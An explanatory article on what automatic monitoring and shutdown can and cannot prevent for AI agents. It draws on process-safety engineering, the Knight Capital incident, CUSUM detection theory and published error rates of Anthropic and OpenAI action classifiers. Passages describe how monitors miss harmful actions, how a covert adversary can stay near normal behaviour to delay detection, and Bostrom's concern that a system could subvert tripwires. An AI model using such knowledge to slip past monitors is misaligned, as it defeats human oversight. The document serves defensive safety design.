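# What automatic monitoring and shutdown can prevent once harm from an AI system has begun to spread

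## Hazards, harms and the difference between detecting and preventing

Automatic monitoring and shutdown stops a system when a measured condition crosses a limit, without waiting for a person to act. In a nuclear reactor, control rods go into the core when the neutron count or the coolant temperature leaves its permitted range. Chemical plants close valves when the pressure runs too high. Stock exchanges in the United States halt trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and close for the day at 20 per cent. People who work on AI safety have proposed the same safeguard for AI systems, especially AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them send messages, delete files, make payments or run code as well as answer questions.

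Stopping a system affects only its future actions. A trading halt usually leaves earlier trades in place, and closing a valve does not return leaked gas to the pipe. The value of a stop therefore depends on when it happens in a sequence of events, and safety engineers have fairly exact terms for describing this.

### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to read invoices from an inbox, look up each supplier's bank account and order the bank to pay. A fraudster posing as a haulage firm that bills by the load emails new account details, and the agent replaces the old ones. A hundred $1,000 invoices from the haulage firm are waiting in the queue, and the agent starts paying them to the new account.

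A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here it is the false account number together with an agent that can pay without anyone's approval. This condition could last for weeks without causing any loss. The hazardous event is the moment when the hazard gets out of control and harm can follow, which in this case is when the agent sends the first payment order. Harm is actual damage to people, property, rights or institutions, and here it occurs when the company's money ends up in a thief's account.

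A hazardous event can occur without causing harm. ISO/IEC (2014), the two international standards bodies, replaced the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event" in the third edition of Guide 51, their guide to including safety in standards. The IADC Lexicon's *Hazardous Event*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, gives the Guide's definition as an event that *can* cause harm, with a gas release, a fire and a loss of buoyancy as examples. If escaped gas disperses without meeting a flame, nobody is burned. Similarly, if a bank happens to hold the first payment order for an hour, the company has not yet lost the money during that time.

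People disagree about which link in a chain of events to call the "hazard". *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article by the consultancy Johner Institute, gives the example of a bug that makes a program display the wrong medicine. The patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine all fit the standard definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm. The institute suggests keeping the term for the last link before the patient takes the medicine, and calling the bug a root cause. The choice affects how a safeguard is scored. Someone who places the hazardous event at the overwriting of the account number will call a stop ten minutes later late, while someone who places it at the first payment may call the same stop prevention.

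Detection means recognising that a hazard, a hazardous event or a harm is present. A program that flags the changed account number has detected the hazard, and an accountant who spots the fortieth payment has detected the harm, but neither has yet changed where the money goes. Prevention means keeping a stated harm from happening. Mitigation reduces the harm after the hazardous event, and recovery restores what someone has lost or compensates them for it, as when the bank gets a payment back or an insurer covers the loss.

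### The bow-tie diagram

*Bow Tie Model*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a diagram of how threats lead to a loss of control over a hazard and then to unwanted consequences. The loss of control is in the middle, with lines running to it from threats on the left and from it to consequences on the right, and the engineer draws barriers along each line. Goteti (2020), a Honeywell safety engineer, relates the two sides to the definition of risk as frequency combined with severity in the slide deck *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*. Barriers on the left make the event less frequent, and those on the right make it less severe. For a chemical plant, he puts the ordinary control system, operator procedures, the relief valve and the emergency shutdown on the left, and gas detection, fire systems, emergency procedures and a call to 911 on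 the right.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* uses the example of a fire or explosion in a ship's magazine. The threats include ignition sources and heat build-up, and the consequences include the loss of the ship. The ministry uses the term "recovery" for the controls on the right of the diagram, which act after the fire or explosion has begun. That term covers both putting out a fire and repairing the hull, but the two need separate names when considering what a shutdown can do.

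The invoice agent's shutdown can belong on either side of the diagram's knot, depending on its timing. If the company's software stops the agent when the account number changes, before any payment order, the shutdown belongs on the left. If the same software sends the same command after the fortieth payment, the shutdown belongs on the right, where it limits a fraud already under way.

The late stop does prevent the forty-first payment, so an engineer who drew a new bow-tie diagram with that payment at the knot could again put the stop on the left, the preventive side. A vendor who claims that a kill switch "prevents fraud" and an auditor who denies it may therefore both be right, about different harms. The claim needs to specify which harm the switch prevents.

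### Prevention controls and detection controls

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) includes a similar distinction. Engineers go through a product or process step by step and list on a worksheet how each step can fail, along with the effects, causes and existing controls. A prevention control acts on a cause to make the failure less frequent, while a detection control finds the cause or the failure once it exists. The team then rates severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, where a 10 for detection means the checks will almost certainly miss the problem. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number".

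Suppose a team rates the fraudulent payment at 7 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which gives a product of 252. The company could require a phone call to the supplier, on a number it already holds, before any change of account, which might lower occurrence to 3. Or it could compare each day's payments overnight with a list of verified accounts, which might lower detection to 3. Either reduction would bring the product to 126, so the two improvements look equal on the worksheet. (The ratings are ranks, so 126 does not mean half the risk.) But the phone call usually prevents the fraudster from getting any money, while the overnight comparison finds the fraud only after the fraudster has received a day's payments.

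The equal credit makes more sense in a factory, where every part has to pass an inspector before it ships. An inspector who finds a cracked part throws it away before it reaches a customer, so detection protects the customer. A payment agent has no such checkpoint unless somebody builds one, and a good score on a detection scale borrowed from manufacturing can hide the fact that it is missing.

### When a detector counts as a protective layer

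Process engineers apply a strict test to the barriers on a bow tie. P2SAC, a process safety centre at Purdue University, defines a barrier as a control, or a group of control elements, that can on its own prevent the event or mitigate its consequences. It also requires the barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. A gas detector alone fails this test because the gas keeps leaking while the detector registers it. Slides from DNV GL & CGE on common faults in bow ties include this mistake of drawing one element of a barrier as if it were the whole barrier.

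What passes the test is a complete chain. Goteti describes a safety instrumented system as sensors, a "logic solver" that decides, and final elements such as valves that act. His worked case is a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and can safely hold 5. An alarm alerts the operator at 3.5 bar, an automatic trip shuts a valve at 3.75, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4. He assumes that the ordinary pressure controller fails once in ten years, that the trip and the relief valve each fail once in a hundred demands, and that escaping gas always ignites. The expected frequency of an explosion is then

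0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00001 per year,

or one in 100,000 years.

Without the shut-off valve, the pressure sensor is as accurate as before and the logic still produces the right output, but the trip fails on every demand. Its factor rises from 0.01 to 1, so the system loses all of its hundredfold protection, however good the sensor is, and the explosion becomes a once-in-a-thousand-years event.

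A person can decide how to respond to an alarm and carry out the response. Goteti's planning values for the failure rate are one in ten for an operator responding to an alarm, and between one in two and certain failure for human performance under stress. An alarm is therefore a layer of protection only if someone is there to read it, and even then it is a weak one. These figures are for process plants, and although the reasoning also applies to AI agents, the numbers would need fresh evidence.

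The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently, which is why Goteti asks for diversity and physical separation between them. This condition is easy to break in software. If the company's fraud monitor checks the supplier's account against the record that the fraudster has already changed, it will find a match at every payment. The agent and the monitor then fail from the same cause, so the monitor adds no protection.

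Four terms follow from the chain:

- A monitor is a process that observes a system and raises a signal when a condition is met.
- A trip is a mechanism that stops the system automatically when that happens.
- Shutdown means ending the operation of a running system, whether a trip or a person does it.
- A safe state is a condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm.

Shutting a system down may not put it in a safe state. A terminology guide by Schneider Electric, which makes industrial drives, reproduces a standard's definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a *specific* hazardous event. One of the stops in the guide slows the motor first and removes the torque only after a set delay, which is sensible if a heavy load would otherwise coast. Killing the invoice agent's program shuts it down, but whether that also achieves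 a safe state depends on whether payment orders are still waiting at the bank.

Goteti's specification also covers failure of the monitor itself. The shut-off valve closes when it loses power. A broken pressure sensor starts a repair timer, and the valve closes when the timer runs out. The equivalent for the agent would be a rule that pauses payments if the fraud monitor has been silent for too long.

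### Tripwires

The idea of a trip entered AI safety largely through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses tripwires as one of several ways to limit what a machine far more intelligent than humans can do. A summary of the chapter at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies distinguishes tripwires by what sets them off. Behavioural tripwires respond to attempts to escape a confined environment, for instance by radio. Ability tripwires respond when regular tests find a new skill or unusually fast improvement. Content tripwires respond to suspicious changes in the machine's internal processing, such as a change in how it represents its final goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that developers should run the tests without the system's knowledge and might combine them with "honey pots", baits that tempt a dangerous system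 into revealing itself.

All of these belong on the left of a bow-tie diagram. Bostrom is considering a machine that is still under development and confined to a box, before any harm has occurred. He thinks controls have to be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. The company has, by contrast, already connected the invoice agent to the bank, so a payment the agent attempts can go through a moment later. A behavioural tripwire on such an agent can prevent harm only if it intercepts attempted payments before they reach the bank.

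Bostrom did not think tripwires were enough, even in the laboratory. An advanced system might subvert them in unforeseen ways, and developers who keep triggering them might lose patience and undo the protection. The reading-group guide quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who found this too gloomy and wanted more thought given to cutting the power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That is a fair reply to the worry that nobody could stop the machine, but it does not address what the machine did before the shutdown.

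### Three questions about a stop

The question of whether a shutdown can prevent harm that has spread combines three questions with different answers: whether it can prevent the first harm, whether it can prevent further harm, and whether it can reverse what has already happened.

Suppose the trip stops the invoice agent after the fortieth of a hundred payments. The stop comes too late to prevent the first harm, which happened thirty-nine payments earlier. It does prevent the remaining sixty payments, provided the agent is the only route by which money leaves. Getting back the money already paid takes a bank, a court or an insurer, and the company has no way to reverse some transfers.

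In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction for much larger harms. They treat the capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems as separate from the capacity to preserve or recover after a catastrophe, though they note that the same institutions may supply both. They also insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. In the invoice case, too, proof that the shutdown works is not evidence that the money can be recovered.

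A little arithmetic shows what improves a stop. Let *N* be the number of invoices, *a* the amount of each, *k* the number paid before the stop takes effect, and *p* the probability that the trip fails and the whole queue goes out. The expected loss, once the fraud has begun, is

*ka* + *p*(*N* − *k*)*a*.

With a hundred invoices of $1,000, a stop after the fortieth and a trip that fails one time in ten, the expected loss is $46,000. If the trip fails only one time in a hundred, the loss falls to $40,600. Keeping the better trip and moving the stop forward to the tenth payment reduces it to $10,900. Greater reliability does not reduce the first term, *ka*, which depends on how soon the stop takes effect. That term is zero only if the stop comes before the first payment, within what engineers call the process safety time, the interval between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety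 function does not act.

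## How much time a monitor and a stop have

Engineers define process safety time in two ways, and the two intervals end at different moments. Both definitions are attributed to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. According to *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, part 4 of the standard measures from a dangerous failure to the time by which the safety action must be complete to prevent the hazardous event. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives a wording from part 2 that measures to the hazardous event itself. The two moments often nearly coincide, but it can be too late to save a chemical reactor several minutes before it bursts. A stop during those minutes falls within the process safety time as part 2 defines it, but doesn't prevent the burst.

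For judging a stop, the part 4 definition is therefore the useful one. It ends at the point of no return, after which stopping the source no longer prevents the harm in question. A stop prevents a harm only if

*detection time* + *decision time* + *time for the stop to take effect* < *time left before the point of no return*.

Roche and Summers (2017), in *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, treat speed as part of whether a safeguard works. Response times also have to be worst-case figures. Analog Devices cites a standard for safety networks under which engineers calculate the slowest possible response and may use measurements only to check that the calculation is plausible, so one quick shutdown in a demonstration would prove little.

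### When the clock starts

A failure usually happens some time before any instrument can register it. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee for the process-industry standard IEC 61511, gives an example on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis. A reactor's cooling pump fails, but coolant keeps flowing for a while under its own momentum. The reactor then begins to warm, but its temperature takes some minutes to leave the normal range and longer to reach the trip point. Even then, the metal sleeve around the thermometer has to heat up before the reading changes.

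Process safety time starts when the pump fails, but the safety system can't act until the thermometer reaches the trip point. Suppose the explosion would come 12 minutes after the pump failure and the thermometer reaches the trip point after 9. That leaves 3 minutes, so a trip that takes 5 minutes finishes 2 minutes after the explosion, even though 5 minutes is well within the process safety time of 12.

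Marszal said in January 2025 that the committee planned to base its speed requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which starts at the trip point. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, similarly separates the time to trip from the response time that remains. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic safety functions (SIFs), also counts from the trip point, because engineers may not know when the initiating event happened. The same problem arises with AI agents. The invoice agent's failure could have started with the fraudster's email, when the account number was overwritten, or with whatever made the agent trust the email, but the first abnormal entry in a log has a definite time.

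With a single measured quantity, the available time is simple to estimate. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use

*time available* = (*value at the hazardous event* − *value at the alarm*) ÷ *rate of change*.

One example is a gas compressor whose outlet normally runs at 62 °C, with an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by a steady 4 degrees a minute (an invented rate), the alarm would leave 10 minutes before the outlet reached its design limit. Lowering the alarm to 70 °C would give 12.5 minutes but cause more false alarms.

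Real temperatures do not rise that evenly, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates with a simulation of the plant. They compared the results with industry guidance that an operator needs at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. The times for the compressor and for high pressure and low liquid level in a distillation column were all well below that. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm to an operator could not count as a protective layer against any of the three.

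### The point of no return in a chemical reactor

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and most of these run faster as they get hotter. Their heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while a cooling jacket removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. The textbook section *Thermal Runaway Reactions* explains that a reaction is under control only while the system can remove heat faster than the reaction produces it. An AIChE glossary (2024) defines the "temperature of no return" as the temperature at which heat production equals the maximum available cooling.

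A hypothetical reactor produces 100 kilowatts of heat at 80 °C, and its heat production doubles with every 10-degree rise. At full cooling, water at 20 °C removes 5 kilowatts for each degree of difference between the reactor and the water.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed by full cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 kW | 300 kW |
| 90 °C | 200 kW | 350 kW |
| 100 °C | 400 kW | 400 kW |
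| 110 °C | 800 kW | 450 kW |

Up to 100 °C, an operator can still bring the temperature down by turning the cooling to full, but at 105 °C full cooling only slows the rise. If the vessel bursts at 150 °C, then between 105 °C and 150 °C it is still intact, but cooling can no longer prevent the burst.

The point of no return also depends on the means of stopping. Injecting a chemical that stops the reaction might still work at 105 °C, while closing the feed might fail at a much lower temperature because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting. Chemical engineers measure this effect with the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines as the temperature the contents can reach after a cooling failure even if the operator shuts off the feed immediately. A large reactor has little surface area for its volume, so without cooling it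 behaves like a perfectly insulated flask, as Industria Química puts it.

AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes an accident of this kind. When a batch is too cold, the reaction slows and unreacted material can accumulate. The operators resumed adding a reagent, and by the time they had finished, the available cooling could no longer control the temperature. The reactor exploded and its top landed about 150 metres away. Nobody was injured, but the company lost £2 million. A trip set for high temperature does not activate while unreacted material builds up in a cold batch.

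### Why engineers aim for half the time

A common rule of thumb is that the whole response should take less than half the available time. Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and works out what it assumes. Valves stick and sensors foul, so a safety function can slow down with age. A design that uses half the time when new leaves room for the response time to double. Doubling over ten years means growing by about 7 per cent a year, which Dearden finds disconcertingly high. For electrical parts and logic that the process cannot foul, he suggests 0.5 per cent a year, which would let a design with a ten-year life use 95 per cent of the time.

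Marszal thinks some engineers get the rule from a version of the sampling theorem, which says that a signal has to be sampled at more than twice its highest frequency to be reconstructed. He says the response only has to take less than the time available, and nothing requires the factor of two.

A monitor for an AI agent needs a margin because software slows down under load, and a faulty agent can generate a great deal of it. A monitor that keeps up with a hundred actions a minute may fall far behind at ten thousand. Dearden's reason for a margin is fouling, which does not affect software. Reserving half the time as margin is a crude allowance for slowdown under load, and Dearden's figures for wear give no reason to think it is the right one.

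### The fault tolerant time interval in cars

Car engineers have a closely related term, the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). It defines the interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The word "shortest" matters because the same fault can be harmless in a parked car but leave very little time on a motorway.

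Detecting the fault and reacting to it must both fit within this interval. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

The end of the interval is also hard to determine. Jones and colleagues note that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a collision-hazard score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors. Engineers choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, introduce the fault in tests and take the shortest time in which the score reaches the threshold. The threshold is still a choice, but others can see the number and dispute it. For an AI agent, the start of the interval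 may be just as open to dispute as the end.

### The invoice agent's timetable

Suppose the invoice agent submits its payments in batches, and the bank settles each batch 20 minutes after receiving it. Until then, revoking the agent's access also cancels the batch. The company's monitor runs every 5 minutes, and the first sign it can detect is the false account number in a submitted batch.

| Step | With a person deciding | Automatic trip |
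|---|---|---|
| Wait for the monitor's next run | 5 min | 5 min |
| Score the batch | 2 min | 2 min |
| Decide | 10 min | 0 min |
| Revoke access | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 18 min | 8 min |

The 5 minutes is the worst case, when a batch arrives just after a run. Makers of industrial controllers also calculate for the worst case. Rockwell Automation's *System Reaction Time* adds the full interval between runs of the safety program to the longest time the program may take, then adds 1 per cent for clock drift.

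With a person deciding, the stop takes effect 2 minutes before the bank settles the batch. That meets the deadline but not the half rule, which allows 10 minutes. A short delay could easily matter, because the money is lost if the person takes 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. The automatic trip takes 8 minutes, which meets both the deadline and the half rule.

Now suppose the agent makes a single payment by instant transfer, which settles in 10 seconds. The automatic trip takes 48 times as long. A better monitor would not stop the payment in time, because revoking access alone takes a minute.

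The agent, the monitor and the trip are the same in both cases, so the time available has to be worked out for each harm rather than once for the whole system. Vestal and Falin do this for chemical plants in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, giving separate guidance for overfilling, high pressure and high temperature.

Sometimes a designer can allow more time for a response instead of making the response faster. Analog Devices describes a robot that works without a cage and has to stop before an approaching person reaches it. Machine-safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to detect the person and brake, the person covers 0.8 metres, so the robot must start to respond while the person is more than 0.8 metres away. The bank's 20-minute delay gives the company time in the same way.

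If the agent instead sends one instant payment of $1,000 each minute, about 18 payments ($18,000) go out before the person's stop takes effect and about 8 ($8,000) before the automatic one does. The loss before a stop is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the response time, and automated systems can make that rate very high.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its automatic order router. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

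In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function.

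The market opened at 9:30. On the eighth server, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without regard to how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it would have to buy back. The final loss works out at just over $10 million for each minute of trading. (This is an average, and stopping the router did not remove the positions Knight already held.)

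Signs of the fault appeared well before the market opened. Between about 8:01 and the 9:30 opening, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The first came 89 minutes before the opening, nearly three times the half-hour at the upper end of the guidance for plant operators. Staff had time to act at that stage, but nobody had recognised the messages as a warning.

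After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading volume was high, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, which made it harder to tell where the new ones came from.

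Knight's technology staff then tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault, because they only needed to know that its output was badly wrong. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

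### What an automatic trip would have changed

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. It did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. The long and short positions totaled about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. If they built up evenly in that account, Knight passed its limit within the first second.

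An automatic shutoff at that limit would have removed the human decision, but it would still have needed time to check the account and take effect. If it had checked the account every 10 seconds and taken 5 seconds to disconnect the router, Knight could have built up about $37 million in unwanted positions, far less than $6.65 billion but still more than eighteen times the limit.

Once a shutdown no longer requires a person to act, the slowest remaining step limits how fast it can happen. In chemical plants this is often the valve. Marszal's standard specification for a trip, or automatic shutdown, is 10 seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Valves close at about an inch a second, so a 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, and a faster computer would shorten the shutdown very little.

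An automatic stop also cannot act before there is a sign of trouble. A stop triggered by the account limit acts only after trades have gone through. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have. Even that stop would have come too late for an investor who traded at a distorted price in the first few seconds. The emails came before any of those trades, so a stop triggered by them could have kept the router out of the market at 9:30, provided such messages were rare enough on ordinary mornings for Knight to act on them.

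## What monitors detect, miss and detect too late

An automatic shutdown triggered by a single odd message, such as the first of Knight's 97 emails, acts early, but it also shuts down the router on days when nothing is wrong. Waiting for more messages makes the alarm more reliable but delays the shutdown. Every monitor that works from uncertain signs faces this trade-off. For one simple kind of monitor, statisticians have calculated how much delay comes with a given rate of false alarms.

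### The CUSUM test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for detecting when a factory's production line has started to go wrong. Factories at the time used control charts, which test each measurement separately and can be very slow to reveal a small, lasting change. Page's test, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

Suppose the invoice agent normally writes to a new outside address in 1 per cent of its actions, and would do so in 8 per cent if an attacker had taken it over. The test then runs as follows:

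1. For each action, divide the probability of what the agent did if it has been taken over by the probability if it has not, and take the natural logarithm. A new address scores ln(0.08/0.01), or about +2.08. Any other action scores ln(0.92/0.99), or about −0.073.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

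Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, write the first three steps as one formula,

*W*(*n*+1) = max(0, *W*(*n*) + log-likelihood ratio of observation *n*+1).

Without the reset to zero, an agent with a long clean record would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a takeover would first have to cancel. One new address raises the total from zero to 2.08, and 29 ordinary actions bring it back to zero. With a threshold of 13.8, the alarm goes off only after at least seven new addresses fairly close together.

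### Lorden's bound on the delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice of when to raise the alarm as a problem of optimal stopping. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first theory that judges such tests by their worst case. He fixed the average time between false alarms, γ, and looked for the smallest average delay that a test could guarantee whenever the change came and whatever had happened before it. For large γ the answer is approximately

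*delay* ≈ ln γ ÷ *D*,

where *D* is the information each observation carries after the change, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). In the example, *D* is the average score per action once the attacker is in control, 0.08 × 2.08 − 0.92 × 0.073, which is just under 0.1.

If the company accepts one false alarm per million actions, ln γ is 13.8. At 0.1 nats per action, the delay is about 138 actions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to language models that start making things up, explains that the test must accumulate ln γ nats of evidence before it raises an alarm, and that each observation adds *D* nats on average.

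| One false alarm per | Delay at 0.1 nats per action | Delay at 0.01 nats per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions | 69 | 691 |
| 1 million actions | 138 | 1,382 |
| 1 billion actions | 207 | 2,072 |

If each action gives the monitor 0.1 nats of information, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 69 actions to the delay, whereas a tenth of the information makes the delay ten times longer. Even a delay of 138 actions is longer than the queue of a hundred invoices. If each payment counts as one action, the company would on average have paid the thief everything before the alarm.

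Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, so a better calculation would not help much, and a faster monitor needs more informative measurements. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its 33 measurements of a model's output carry about 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word). At one false alarm per million tokens, the lower bound on detection delay would then be about 4 tokens.

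The false-alarm rate applies to each action, so the number of false alarms is easy to underestimate. At a rate of one in a million, a company with a thousand agents that each take a thousand actions a day will get one false alarm a day on average.

The result assumes that observations are independent of one another and follow one known pattern before the change and another known pattern after it. AI agents don't satisfy these assumptions very well, because an agent's actions depend heavily on its previous ones and nobody knows in advance how a misbehaving agent will behave. Statisticians have extended the theory to dependent observations, but a company that guesses the second pattern wrongly will usually detect the change later than the formula predicts. The formula is also an approximation that becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer, and it describes the worst case, which Veeravalli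 and Banerjee call a somewhat pessimistic measure.

Another assumption is that the behaviour after the change does not depend on how the company has set the monitor. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) drops this assumption. Their adversary knows the permitted rate of false alarms and stays close enough to normal behaviour to shrink *D*. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer could make detection about a thousand times slower. In their model, staying closer to normal also reduces the damage the adversary does at each step, though slower detection gives it more steps.

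### When almost every alarm is false

Some actions are alarming on their own, such as a command that deletes a customer database. A monitor that checks actions one at a time can recognise them immediately, but such actions are rare.

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Over ten million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

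| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless actions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. A perfect catch rate would add only one more. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

If every alarm stops the system automatically, the company gets about a hundred needless stops for each justified one. If a stop costs $500 in lost work, that is about $50,000 in needless stops for each harmful action interrupted, which is worth paying to avoid a million-dollar loss but not a single $1,000 invoice. Staff who see a hundred needless stops in a row are also likely to raise the alarm threshold or turn off the automatic stop.

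People would need about 840 hours to review the 10,100 alarms at five minutes each, or about eight and a half hours for each real one. A reviewer could dismiss every alarm without looking and be right 99 per cent of the time, because only about 100 of them are real.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that people do slip into this habit. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running commands. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session,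 and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement. Still, neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. Users also reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts, which suggests that people examine requests more carefully when they are fewer and larger.

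### Measured error rates

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, passes risky actions to a language-model classifier, which allows or blocks each one before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, which reasons about them before deciding.

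OpenAI built a similar arrangement to keep ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether it is dangerous.

| Monitor | Test cases | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage | 52 real dangerous actions; 10,000 ordinary ones | 6.6% | 8.5% of ordinary actions |
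| Anthropic, both stages | the same | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary actions |
| Anthropic, both stages | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| OpenAI, biology classifier | sample resembling real traffic | 4% | 26% of flags |
| OpenAI, reasoning monitor | deliberately hard cases | 16% | 35% of flags |

In the first two rows, which cover the same system, adding the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 21 but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Such cases are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

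In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier could take that as permission for a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would be a serious problem if every alarm ended the session. Auto mode blocks only the flagged action and lets the agent look for another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. It calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if no user is available. This partly addresses the base-rate problem, because a company can tolerate many more false alarms when each one causes little disruption.

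OpenAI's last column, unlike Anthropic's, gives the share of flags that were wrong, which depends on how common the target is in the test cases. The biology classifier looks for a common topic, so about three-quarters of its flags are right. If only one conversation in 100,000 were about biology, a much larger share of the same classifier's flags would be wrong. A company therefore can't expect a figure like this from a system card to hold for its own traffic.

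Monitors do worse on harder tests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the harmful actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the test covered only 253 actions and an AI model did most of the labelling, with some human checks. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3 per cent, so some of the missed actions never reached it. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without calling the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review those edits later.

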